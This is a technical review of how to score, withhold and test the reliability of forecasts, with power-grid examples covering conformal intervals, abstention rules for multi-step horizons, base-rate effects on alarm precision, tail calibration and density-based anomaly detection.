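Language models also forecast news events and can attach a confidence to each answer. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 forecasting systems built on four language models. Every day, their software used news from 125 websites to write questions about events that would be decided the following day, so no model could look up the answers.

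On questions with a fixed set of answers, the systems were right 69.5% to 73.8% of the time. Their confidence had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% to 81% of the time.

The most accurate system was right 73.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.725 for detecting its own errors. Another system was right 70.3% of the time but had a higher AUROC, 0.812. Someone who could check a few answers by hand might do better with the second system.

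Chen and colleagues also generated harder questions aimed at one system's known weaknesses. The system's accuracy fell from 60% to 53% and its Brier score worsened from 0.52 to 0.58, but its AUROC stayed at 0.68, so its confidence still separated right answers from wrong answers about as well as before. If its average confidence stayed the same, its calibration must have changed by 7 points.

The pattern is similar in football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked language models to predict wins, draws and losses, then grouped each model's predictions by its stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident. The stated confidence therefore ranks the predictions, but according to the paper it isn't a calibrated probability of being right. Much of the ranking may come from models recognising matches with a clear favourite, which a bookmaker's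 odds would also show.

An earlier study, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), found that language models mostly gave lower probabilities than prediction markets to events that later happened. This can happen even when the models are calibrated, because the markets may have more information. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster that gives every event 50% is calibrated. So is a market that gives 80% to half the events and 20% to the rest, if 80% of the first group and 20% of the second happen. Among the events that happened, the market's average probability is 68%, compared with the forecaster's 50%.

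### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule is to check a fixed number of forecasts each night, such as the twenty ranked worst out of 5,000. This requires only a good ranking and keeps the workload constant, but the number of checks doesn't change with how bad the night's forecasts are. In calm weather the staff may check twenty sound forecasts, while in a storm the twenty-first may be worse than anything they checked all month.

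With a *threshold*, the number of checks can vary. To withhold about 10% of forecasts, the operator can score a set of past forecasts and set the threshold at the score that the riskiest 10% exceeded. The models must not have been trained on those past forecasts, because memorised outcomes would make the threshold too strict for new ones.

Setting this threshold requires only scores, not outcomes. It controls how many forecasts the operator withholds but does not guarantee anything about the errors of the rest. The coverage, or share of forecasts kept, is also approximate. If past and new forecasts are *exchangeable*, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution, the true coverage of a 90% threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 past forecasts and about 1 point with 1,000. Real coverage can be much further off. FiTEM, the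 energy-based method described earlier, missed some of its coverage targets by more than 20 points.

*Conformal prediction* does give a guarantee, but it is about how often an interval contains the outcome. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) applies the simplest version to pretrained forecasters. The method ranks the absolute errors of n held-out forecasts from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 forecasts and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 8 megawatts, every new forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 8 megawatts. The interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time if the forecasts are exchangeable.

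Since all the intervals have the same width, they can't be used to rank forecasts by uncertainty. Like the mixture in the first example, they are calibrated on average but uninformative about any particular forecast. Achour and colleagues mainly report a version with a separate width for each series, which can show that one substation is harder to forecast than another but not which days at a substation will be forecast badly. They also found that pretrained forecasters make the method more stable, because these models need no training on the operator's data, so nearly all of it can be used for calibration. This would also leave more data for setting a threshold.

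### A guarantee on the forecasts that remain

The operator needs past outcomes as well as scores to guarantee the quality of the issued forecasts. Suppose a forecast is bad if it is off by more than 10 megawatts, and the operator wants at most 2% of issued forecasts to be bad. The operator picks a threshold, applies it to held-out forecasts and counts how many of those that pass are bad.

The operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of bad forecasts is below 2% if 1,000 issued forecasts contain no more than 12 bad ones. If the true rate were 2%, a count that low would occur less than 5% of the time. An observed rate of 2%, or 20 bad forecasts, isn't enough, because it could be luck. If none of the issued forecasts are bad, 149 are enough.

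Trying several thresholds on the same data and keeping the most convenient one would invalidate this guarantee, since one of them may pass by luck. With ten candidates, one safe correction is to test each at a tenth of the permitted error, 0.5% instead of 5%, which lowers the allowed number of bad forecasts from 12 to 9 in 1,000. Another safe correction is to test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure.

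The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The forecaster, the scoring model and the list of thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at the held-out outcomes.
- New forecasts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so the guarantee lapses when the data change.
- The held-out forecasts are independent of each other.

The last assumption is unrealistic on a power grid, where one wrong weather forecast can spoil hundreds of load forecasts on the same night. If the 1,000 forecasts come from 100 nights, ten per night, and bad forecasts on the same night have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 357 independent forecasts. Even a valid guarantee holds only on average, so many good forecasts elsewhere can hide a substation where 20% of the issued forecasts are bad.

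Guaranteeing a limit on the average squared error is harder. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires a maximum possible squared error. If no error can exceed 100 megawatts, that maximum is 10,000. With 1,000 independent forecasts and 95% confidence, the bound is the observed average plus 387, which is too loose to be useful when a typical squared error is 25. Bounds that use the observed variance can be tighter, but limiting the share of bad forecasts is usually more practical.

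Withholding can also be abused. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can make it artificially uncertain about chosen cases, and so deny people a service while keeping the model's accuracy high. A calibration check can help expose this, because the model will be right more often in those cases than its stated confidence implies.

### The best rule for withholding all or part of a forecast

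A day-ahead forecast may be reliable until the evening and doubtful after that. Withholding all of it would discard the reliable hours, but deciding separately for every hour could leave scattered gaps. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for each of three options: issuing all or nothing, issuing only the early part, and issuing any one unbroken interval.

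Let ρ_t be the conditional risk of step t. The aim is to issue at least a required share of all steps while minimising the selective risk, defined here as the total expected error of the issued steps divided by their expected number.

If the operator must issue all or nothing, the best rule is to issue a forecast when

ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_H < τ

where H is the number of steps and the threshold τ is set to give the required coverage. The proof is a swapping argument. If a rule issues a forecast above the threshold and withholds one below it, exchanging the two leaves the coverage the same and reduces the risk. Forecasts exactly at the threshold go into a lottery. For the forecaster with the same mixture every time, all the sums are equal, so the best available rule is a lottery for everything.

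For squared error and well-predicted means, this sum is the sum of the variances. Likelihood depends on the product of the variances, so ranking whole forecasts by likelihood is generally not optimal for this purpose, even if the density is perfectly accurate.

To issue only the early part, the operator chooses the number of steps e, from 0 to H, that minimises

ρ_1 + … + ρ_e − γe

Here γ works like a reward for each step issued. It equals the best rule's selective risk, plus an extra amount when the required coverage forces the operator to issue more steps than would otherwise be best. The interval rule is the same except that it also chooses the first step. Both proofs turn the ratio of error to number of steps into a difference, which can be minimised separately for each forecast.

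For example, take three substations with four-hour forecasts and a requirement to issue eight of the twelve hours. The table lists the expected squared error of each hour and what each rule issues:

| Substation | Expected squared errors | Total | All or nothing | Early part | One interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6, 11 | 20 | Nothing | Hours 1–2 | Hours 1–2 |
| 2 | 9, 2, 1, 2 | 14 | Hours 1–4 | Hours 1–4 | Hours 2–4 |
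| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 15 | Hours 1–4 | Hours 1–2 | Hours 1–3 |
| Average error per issued hour | | | 3.63 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The all-or-nothing rule withholds substation 1 because it has the largest total. The early-part rule gives the required eight hours with γ = 4. At substation 1, the running total of errors minus 4 per hour is −3, −5, −3 and 4, so the minimum is at two hours. The interval rule gives eight hours with γ = 5.5.

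Substation 2 shows why the early-part rule has to compare whole stretches. Its first hour has an error of 9, more than the reward of γ = 4, so a program that stopped before the first hour whose error exceeded γ would issue nothing. But the running totals of error minus reward are 5, 3, 0 and −2. The three later hours more than offset the first, so issuing all four is best. Stradiotti and colleagues' informal description, in which the forecaster adds a step only if its risk is below γ, is therefore accurate only when the risk rises steadily over the horizon, whereas their formula is correct either way.

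### From the theorems to working algorithms

The true conditional risks are unknown, so Stradiotti and colleagues estimate them with a network trained with β-NLL that outputs a forecast and a variance for every step. They then use held-out series to set τ by the quantile method described above, or γ by binary search. The binary search works because raising the reward never reduces the number of steps issued. If no value gives exactly the right coverage, the program chooses at random between the two closest values.

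The algorithms were tested on 24 public datasets with between 380 and 38,400 series each and horizons of 6 to 50 steps. The data include brain recordings, COVID cases in British local authorities and temperatures around the world. The forecaster was a small recurrent network. Each experiment used 60% of the series for training, 20% for setting thresholds and 20% for testing, with ten random splits and six coverage targets from 70% to 95%.

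For withholding whole forecasts, the comparison was with three other scores: the summed widths of conformal intervals that adapt to each series, the summed widths of predicted quantile intervals, and the summed standard deviations from 100 runs with Monte Carlo dropout. The summed variances gave a lower selective risk on 22 of the 24 datasets. The average reduction was 14% against each of the first two scores and 19% against dropout. The table gives the selective risk (mean squared error per issued step) on four of the datasets at 70% coverage:

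| Dataset | Summed variances | Conformal widths | Quantile widths | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperatures (ERA5) | 0.0044 | 0.0062 | 0.0067 | 0.0136 |
| Brain recordings | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.224 |
| Refrigeration | 0.574 | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.827 |
| Swedish leaf shapes | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.268 |

Part of this advantage comes from more accurate forecasts rather than better ranking, because the rival methods were trained with different losses and so produced different forecasts as well as different scores. On the refrigeration data, the selective risk was 21% lower than with quantile widths at 70% coverage, but it was already 18% lower at 95% coverage, where the methods had withheld very little. Most of that gap probably reflects more accurate forecasts. On the global temperature data, the selective risk was 34% lower at 70% coverage and 8% lower at 95%, so ranking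 probably mattered more there. Applying all four scores to the forecasts of one network would separate the two effects.

Issuing only the early part of some forecasts reduced the selective risk by a further 7% on average compared with all-or-nothing withholding. Allowing the issued part to be any interval of the horizon reduced it by about another 2%. The second gain is small because uncertainty usually grows over the horizon, so the best interval normally starts at the first step. But on two datasets, one of electricity demand and one of robot movements, the interval started later for nearly 40% of the test series, and the risk was noticeably lower.

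Flexibility also helped on chlorine-level data. At 70% coverage, the selective risk was 0.0048 for whole forecasts, 0.0038 for early parts and 0.0034 for intervals. The three were nearly equal on the global temperature data. Cutting every forecast off after the same number of steps did much worse, with a risk of 0.0105 on the chlorine data and 0.0160 on the temperatures. An operator who stopped trusting all forecasts after a fixed hour would therefore lose most of the benefit.

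### What changes for a grid operator

Each series in these experiments supplies only one forecast, so although the variances can distinguish difficult series from easy ones, we can't tell whether they would pick out the days with bad forecasts at one substation. The splits were also random, so for temperatures the program set its thresholds on some locations and tested them on others over the same dates, whereas a grid operator would have to set them on past dates and use them on future ones. Stradiotti and colleagues also note that their method is designed for ambiguous cases, not for inputs unlike the training data.

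The rules also treat forecasts for all steps as equally valuable. At a solar park, where output at night is almost perfectly predictable, the interval rule could reach its coverage target by issuing forecasts of zero output at night and withholding the daytime forecasts that the operator needs. Replacing the reward γ with γw_t, where w_t is the value of a forecast for hour t, would solve this, and w_t could be zero at night. The proof still works if coverage is measured in total value instead of hours.

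The operator needs a fallback for each withheld forecast, since Alliander's day-ahead forecasts to TenneT can't stop at 6 PM. The fallback could be last week's load at the same hour or a correction by the control-room staff, and it also has an expected error. If the fallback costs nothing to use and its expected squared error for hour t is b_t, the total error is lowest when the operator replaces only the forecasts for hours in which ρ_t is larger than b_t. At substation 2, if the fallback had an expected squared error of 6 in every hour, the operator would replace only the first hour's forecast. This rule needs no coverage target, but ρ_t and b_t must be in the same units and well calibrated, because a good ranking alone can't determine which forecast is better.

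## When large errors are rare

Thoma and colleagues counted a forecast as bad if its error was among the largest 5% in the test set, so the share of bad forecasts is the same however good the forecaster is. An operator is more likely to care about a fixed limit, such as an error big enough to overload a cable. Errors of that size might occur once in a thousand forecasts.

### Most flags become false alarms

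RECOWN's least likely 5% of forecasts included 75% of the bad ones. In a batch of 5,000 forecasts with 250 bad ones, flagging the least likely 5% would flag 250 forecasts. On average, 187.5 of these would be bad and 62.5 would be good, so about 1.3% of the 4,750 good forecasts would be flagged.

Let π be the share of forecasts that are bad, T the capture rate, and F the share of good forecasts that the score flags. Then

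precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table keeps T at 75% and F at 1.3% and changes only how common bad forecasts are:

| Share of forecasts that are bad | Bad forecasts in 5,000 | Bad forecasts flagged | Good forecasts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 187.5 | 62.5 | 75% |
| 1% | 50 | 37.5 | 65 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 3.75 | 66 | 5% |

If each check takes 15 minutes, finding one bad forecast takes 20 minutes in the first row and more than four and a half hours in the last. When 0.1% of forecasts are bad, a team with time for twenty checks a night would find about one bad forecast each night, assuming precision is the same all the way down the list. Twenty random checks a night would find one every fifty nights. Whether the improvement justifies the work depends on how serious a missed failure would be.

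Catching more failures would hardly improve precision. Even if the score caught all five failures, precision at a 0.1% failure rate would be only 7%. Reaching 50% precision at the original capture rate would require flagging no more than 0.075% of good forecasts.

The same arithmetic is well known in computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) describes a small network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also warns that staff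 who get too many false alarms may ignore the real ones.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. Their detector flags sudden moves in American share-index futures, which should mark economic announcements. On the central bank's meeting dates, all 126 detections were real. On the first Fridays of each month, when employment figures usually come out, 91% were real. On a wider range of business days, only about a tenth of which had the inflation announcement the detector was meant to find, 18% were real. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for these days, while the formula above predicted 17.7%.

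The detector's rule required a two-minute price move of more than ten times the standard deviation for one second. This threshold was too low, because random moves accumulate, and over 120 seconds their standard deviation is about eleven times the one-second value. The rule therefore accepted 36% of periods in which nothing had happened. This error wasn't visible on the meeting dates, because every one of them had an announcement.

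The last row of the earlier table describes a grid where failures are rarer but the score's two rates are unchanged. Precision can be even lower if the operator instead applies a stricter definition of failure to the same batch. RECOWN would still flag 250 of the 5,000 forecasts, so if only five count as bad, precision can't exceed 2%. The operator would need a shorter list, and its capture rate is unknown.

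### Inverse error weights neglect failures

RECOWN's loss divides each forecast's log-likelihood by the square of its squared error. Suppose ordinary forecasts have a squared error of 1, and one in a thousand fails with a squared error of 10. Each failure gets a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary forecast. All the failures together get about 0.001% of the total weight, so deleting them from the training data would make almost no difference.

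The scoring model can still give a failed forecast a low likelihood if that forecast looks unlike the accurate ones. For example, a stuck meter might lead to a flat forecast for a substation whose load peaks every afternoon. Few accurate forecasts look like that, so it should score badly. But the scoring model can't flag the wind farm's price-driven shutdowns, because the context before them looks like an ordinary week.

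Many failures will lie between these extremes, in groups of similar forecasts of which some fail. If the scoring model can't separate the forecasts within a group, and a share r of them fail, its learned likelihood is proportional to the group's size times

(1 − r) + 0.01r

A failure rate of 10% in a group of forecasts, a hundred times the average, lowers the group's log-likelihood by only 0.10. A group of good forecasts that is half as common has a log-likelihood 0.69 lower, so staff would check those good forecasts first. The failure rate has to reach about 50% before it lowers the log-likelihood as much as halving the group's size does. At 99%, the log-likelihood falls by 3.9, and the group stands out.

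Even this effect occurs only if the scoring model has to compromise between contexts, since the weights may not affect an unrestricted one. By contrast, a network that predicts expected squared error should give 1.9 instead of 1 for the group with a 10% failure rate. But it would have few failures to learn from, only about ten in 10,000 training forecasts.

### Weighting failures more heavily

One remedy is to train a classifier to predict failures, giving them extra weight during training. If failures make up 0.1% of the data, a weight of 999 makes the two classes count equally, but it also multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 999. A forecast with a true failure probability of 1% then gets a predicted probability of 91%. An ideal classifier would still rank the forecasts in the same order, so the operator would check the same twenty. But a rule that withholds forecasts with a predicted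 failure probability above 10% would withhold far too many.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured this cost for two kinds of tree-based classifier on five public datasets, in which the rarer class made up between 35% and 1.4% of cases. The table gives averages over all of them:

| Change to the training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| More weight on rare cases | 0.058 | 0.861 |
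| Synthetic rare cases added (SMOTE) | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Rare cases duplicated | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Common cases discarded | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Discarding common cases did by far the most damage. On the dataset with only 34 rare cases, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, because another set of about 50 cases gave the same result. But that set was also balanced between the classes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing.

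Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data lowered their calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of such methods, describes simulations in which recalibration didn't always fix the calibration. It also describes a study of logistic regression in which resampling didn't improve AUROC, and moving the decision threshold improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms as much as resampling did. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected reported a measure of calibration.

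### The forecaster's dilemma

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight in training distorts forecast distributions in a similar way. If training multiplies the loss by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the density that minimizes the expected loss is proportional to w(y)p(y|x) instead of the true p(y|x). For the forecast with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5, the true chance of a load above 110 is 2.3%. If training counted those outcomes ten times, the model would learn to predict 19%.

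Testing forecasts only on extreme outcomes is the limiting case, where all other outcomes get zero weight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that such a test can rank a bad forecaster above a perfect one. In its simulation, each outcome is a predictable part plus noise with twice the variance of that part. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly. The "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster always predicts the overall average of zero.

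| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest outcomes average about 2.1, but only about 0.7 of that is predictable and the rest is noise. The perfect forecaster's predictions therefore appear far too low. The extremist's predictions average 3.2, which is closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because noise then contributes little to extreme outcomes.

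Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, found the same effect in real forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They trained one model with the usual continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and another with extra weight on high observed winds. On days when the wind exceeded each station's 90th percentile, the second model's root-mean-square error was 86% lower. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for exceeding that threshold was 18% worse over all days.

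### Training for calibrated tails

A *threshold-weighted* CRPS avoids this problem. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the outcome only at values above a threshold, but it does so every day, so a forecast that gave a high probability of a gale is still penalized if the day is calm. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 on this measure and the extremist scored 0.575 (lower is better).

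Wessel and colleagues also trained wind models on this score. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the score improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS got 3.6% worse for one of the two distribution shapes. A mixture with 60% weight on the ordinary model and 40% on the model trained on this score kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Training on single stations brought little benefit, and the method needed data from many stations, with more stations needed for the 90th percentile than for the 80th.

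Better scores don't guarantee that the stated probabilities of extreme events are right. A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extremes, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced a separate test. *Tail calibration* at a given threshold requires the average stated probability of exceeding the threshold to match how often outcomes exceed it. The outcomes above the threshold must also be distributed as the forecasts predicted. For example, half of them should be above the predicted median for cases that exceed the threshold.

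In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tried to train models directly for tail calibration. They forecast wind speed three days ahead at the same 124 stations and set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They used a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. All three were poorly calibrated in the tail after ordinary CRPS training.

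The researchers then added either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss. The table gives the change in each kind of error on later data, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Model and addition to the loss | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.09% | −0.12% |
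| Linear, tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% | +1.16% |
| Neural network, weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.11% | −0.28% |
| Neural network, tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% | +0.73% |
| Generative, weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.15% | −0.43% |
| Generative, tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% | +2.03% |

The weighted score is the better choice here. It nearly halved the tail calibration error in all three models and made ordinary forecasts only slightly worse. The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and the model's tail calibration error fell by more in absolute terms.

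The last column, threshold-weighted CRPS, matters most for flagging. It measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells windy days from calm ones. It improved by less than half a percent at best, and it got worse with the tail penalty. These models gave better calibrated probabilities of strong wind, but they were hardly any better at predicting which days would have it. Strong wind also doesn't always mean a large error, since a gale can be forecast well.

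Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The copies had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely, and for the neural network it ranged from reasonable to severely wrong. If an operator chose a copy by its average score, its tail calibration would be left to chance. The added terms reduced this variation, helping the worst copies most and slightly harming some that were already good.

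The researchers wanted to study higher thresholds but didn't have enough data. Winds above the threshold they used are still 25 times as common as failures that affect one forecast in a thousand.

### What ten failures can prove

Suppose a test on 10,000 forecasts includes ten failures, and the score flags eight of them. The capture rate is 80%, but the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 55% to 105%. If the score had flagged all ten, the interval would have zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines this problem in tests of language models. In its simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 cases.

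They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For k successes in n cases, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for eight of ten and 72% to 100% for ten of ten. It isn't exact either. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its true coverage can drop to 89% in an extreme example with 11 cases and a success rate of 95%.

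A score with a true catch rate of 50% would catch at least eight of ten failures in about 5% of tests. If a developer tried ten such scores with independent results, there would be a 43% chance that at least one did this well. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side takes around 60 failures, since catching 48 of 60 gives an interval of 68% to 88%. At one failure per thousand forecasts, that requires about 60,000 forecasts.

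An operator with 5,000 substations makes that many forecasts in 12 nights, but a single storm could cause most of the failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that error bars were unreliable in small samples, even with a standard correction for related cases.

The rate of false alarms is much easier to measure because good forecasts are plentiful. If the score flags 130 of the 9,990 good forecasts, the interval for that rate is about 1.1% to 1.5%. Precision is therefore low whatever the true capture rate. With a false alarm rate of 1.3% and one failure per thousand forecasts, precision is about 4% if the capture rate is 49% and about 7% if it is 94%.

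### Testing the flags

A capture rate on its own invites the same exaggeration as a test on extreme outcomes, because flagging every forecast catches every failure. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by their outcomes is what causes the trouble, while grouping them by the forecast is safe. For warning scores, this means dividing the forecasts into flagged and unflagged before the outcomes arrive, then counting the failures in both groups:

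| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,860 |

Here 5.8% of the flagged forecasts failed, compared with 0.02% of the others. The two unflagged failures deserve as much attention as the eight flagged ones, since they may share a cause that the score can't detect.

The threshold and the definition of failure both have to be fixed in advance, because with so few failures, a small change to either can change the capture rate a lot. Lowering the threshold to include one more failure raises the capture rate from 80% to 90%. Redefining a failure as an error above 12 megawatts instead of 10 raises it from 80% to 89% if the new definition excludes only one failure and that failure had been missed.

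The operator should also store the original forecasts. If staff correct a flagged forecast and the system keeps only the corrected version, a successful warning will look like a false alarm.

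## When the data change

A score that ranked past forecasts well can fail after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, Inácio and colleagues' error predictor ranked forecasts less well on new collections of series until it adapted to them, and SASF accepted no forecasts on test data at some of its thresholds.

Sometimes the context is unfamiliar, as in a heatwave hotter than any in the training data. This changes the model's input, so a score may detect it. At other times the context looks ordinary, but the relationship between context and outcome has changed. A score can't detect this until the outcomes arrive, because the model's input looks the same as before.

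### Familiar contexts with new outcomes

Suppose an electricity supplier raises its price between 5 PM and 8 PM, starting on Tuesday. On Monday, a forecaster that doesn't receive tariffs as an input predicts a load of 100 megawatts for Tuesday at 6 PM. Under the old tariff, the load would have had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Under the new one, households put off charging their cars, so the mean falls to 80, while the standard deviation stays at 5. The expected squared error is 25 under the old tariff and 25 + 20² = 425 under the new one.

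No score computed on Monday can distinguish these two worlds. Each score has the form g(x, f(x), u), where x is the context, f(x) is the forecast and u is any random numbers the program draws, as in Monte Carlo dropout. The contexts, the forecaster and the random numbers are the same in both worlds, so the scores are too. This applies to density, variance, entropy, energies, ensemble disagreement and learned error predictors.

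A rule therefore flags the same share of forecasts under either tariff. If it flags 5% under the old tariff, when all are sound, it also flags 5% under the new one, when all are bad. Its capture rate after the change equals its false alarm rate before, so it catches bad forecasts no better than random checking would. If the new tariff affects only some substations, the score may happen to rank those high because they were already volatile, but it would have ranked them just as high without the new tariff.

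Experience with earlier tariff changes doesn't remove this limit. If a change like this one had followed 1% of similar contexts, the best possible error predictor would give each context an expected squared error of 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 425 = 29. That is right on average but 396 too low on the evening the tariff changes.

The operator can get past the limit only with more information. Some comes from the outcomes. By 2 PM on Wednesday, the context includes one evening under the new tariff and begins to look unfamiliar. The operator can also add the tariff as an input to the scoring model. But if that input was always 0 in training, the new rule becomes an unfamiliar context, which brings its own difficulties. One is that the gradients for the input's weights were also 0, so the network's response to a 1 depends on its random starting weights.

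### Why an unfamiliar context can get a high density

Forecasts in unfamiliar contexts should get low densities, because RECOWN's forecaster and scoring model are separate networks and nothing in training makes their outputs match where there was no data. If the forecaster predicts 130 megawatts in a heatwave and the scoring model puts most of its density near 110, the forecast gets a low density.

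However, the width of the scoring model's density also depends on the context. In RECOWN, this dependence comes from two networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the graph of each network's output consists of flat pieces joined together. As the input moves away from the training data in any fixed direction, the output eventually follows a straight line.

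Suppose temperature is one of the inputs, and the training data run from 0 to 20 °C. Load is harder to predict on cold days, so the network has learned a standard deviation that falls from 8 megawatts at 0 °C to 4 at 20 °C, with its logarithm linear in temperature. If this trend continues above 20 °C, the standard deviation at 35 °C is 2.4 megawatts. The log-density at the mean is −2.31 at 20 °C and −1.79 at 35 °C. The heatwave forecast therefore looks safer than any in the training range, although air conditioning may make its error far larger.

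Disagreement between the two networks could still reveal the problem. If their predictions at 35 °C differ by 5 megawatts, the log-density falls to −4.00 and the forecast stands out. If they differ by only 1 megawatt, the log-density is −1.87, still higher than at 20 °C. A small difference is plausible because the scoring model learned from the forecaster's outputs and may extrapolate in the same way.

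Thoma and colleagues write that a measure of uncertainty should help detect events that make forecasts less accurate, such as a pandemic, but they didn't test RECOWN on such an event. Three of RECOWN's four developers later worked on *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun and colleagues, 2023), a study of how sum-product networks handle unfamiliar data. Researchers had generally assumed that these networks were robust because their probabilities are exact. Ventola and colleagues trained one to classify photographs of house numbers and used the entropy of its answers to reject unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers, this method rejected only 24% of the images in LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes.

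Ventola and colleagues improved on this by adapting Monte Carlo dropout. In a single pass from the leaves to the top, their method calculates how much the network's output would vary if random branches were switched off. Over all thresholds, this raised the precision of rejecting LSUN images 2.7-fold. However, the experiments concern classification, and in RECOWN, switching off branches of the sum-product network wouldn't reveal an error in the ReLU networks that set the branches' weights.

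### Density models and foreign images

The idea of using density to recognise unfamiliar inputs is older than RECOWN. It relies on a model of the density of inputs, p(x), giving low values to images unlike its training data, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such models can give them high values. The table shows their results for a normalising flow called Glow in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-density divided by the number of values in an image. Lower numbers mean higher density.

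| Training images | Training set | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

A flow trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, gave images of house numbers a natural log-density about 2,290 higher on average than new CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers higher densities. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

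Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the term in a flow's density that measures stretching and squeezing, but flows in which this term was constant had the same problem. They then attributed the problem to the foreign images having a smaller variance and lying in a region where the model's density was high.

The same could happen with load data. Suppose readings at a substation usually deviate from its normal daily pattern with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and a density model has learned this distribution exactly. The meter then fails, and the data system fills the gap with typical values whose deviations have a standard deviation of only 2 megawatts. The average log-density per reading rises from −3.72 to −3.24. If the deviations were independent, two weeks of filled-in readings would have a log-density about 645 higher than two weeks of real ones, so a check for low densities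 would pass them.

Researchers have since offered many other explanations, which Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) review in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* Some attribute the effect to simplicity, because images that compress well tend to get high densities. Others attribute it to errors in the fitted density, or to flows learning how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the image depicts.

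Another explanation is that a point can have high density without being typical. For 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, density is highest where every value is zero, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point. A *typicality test* therefore rejects densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low, so it would catch the invented meter readings.

### Density depends on the coordinates

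Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better density models can't fully solve the problem. A change of units preserves the ranking of values by density, but a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can reverse it.

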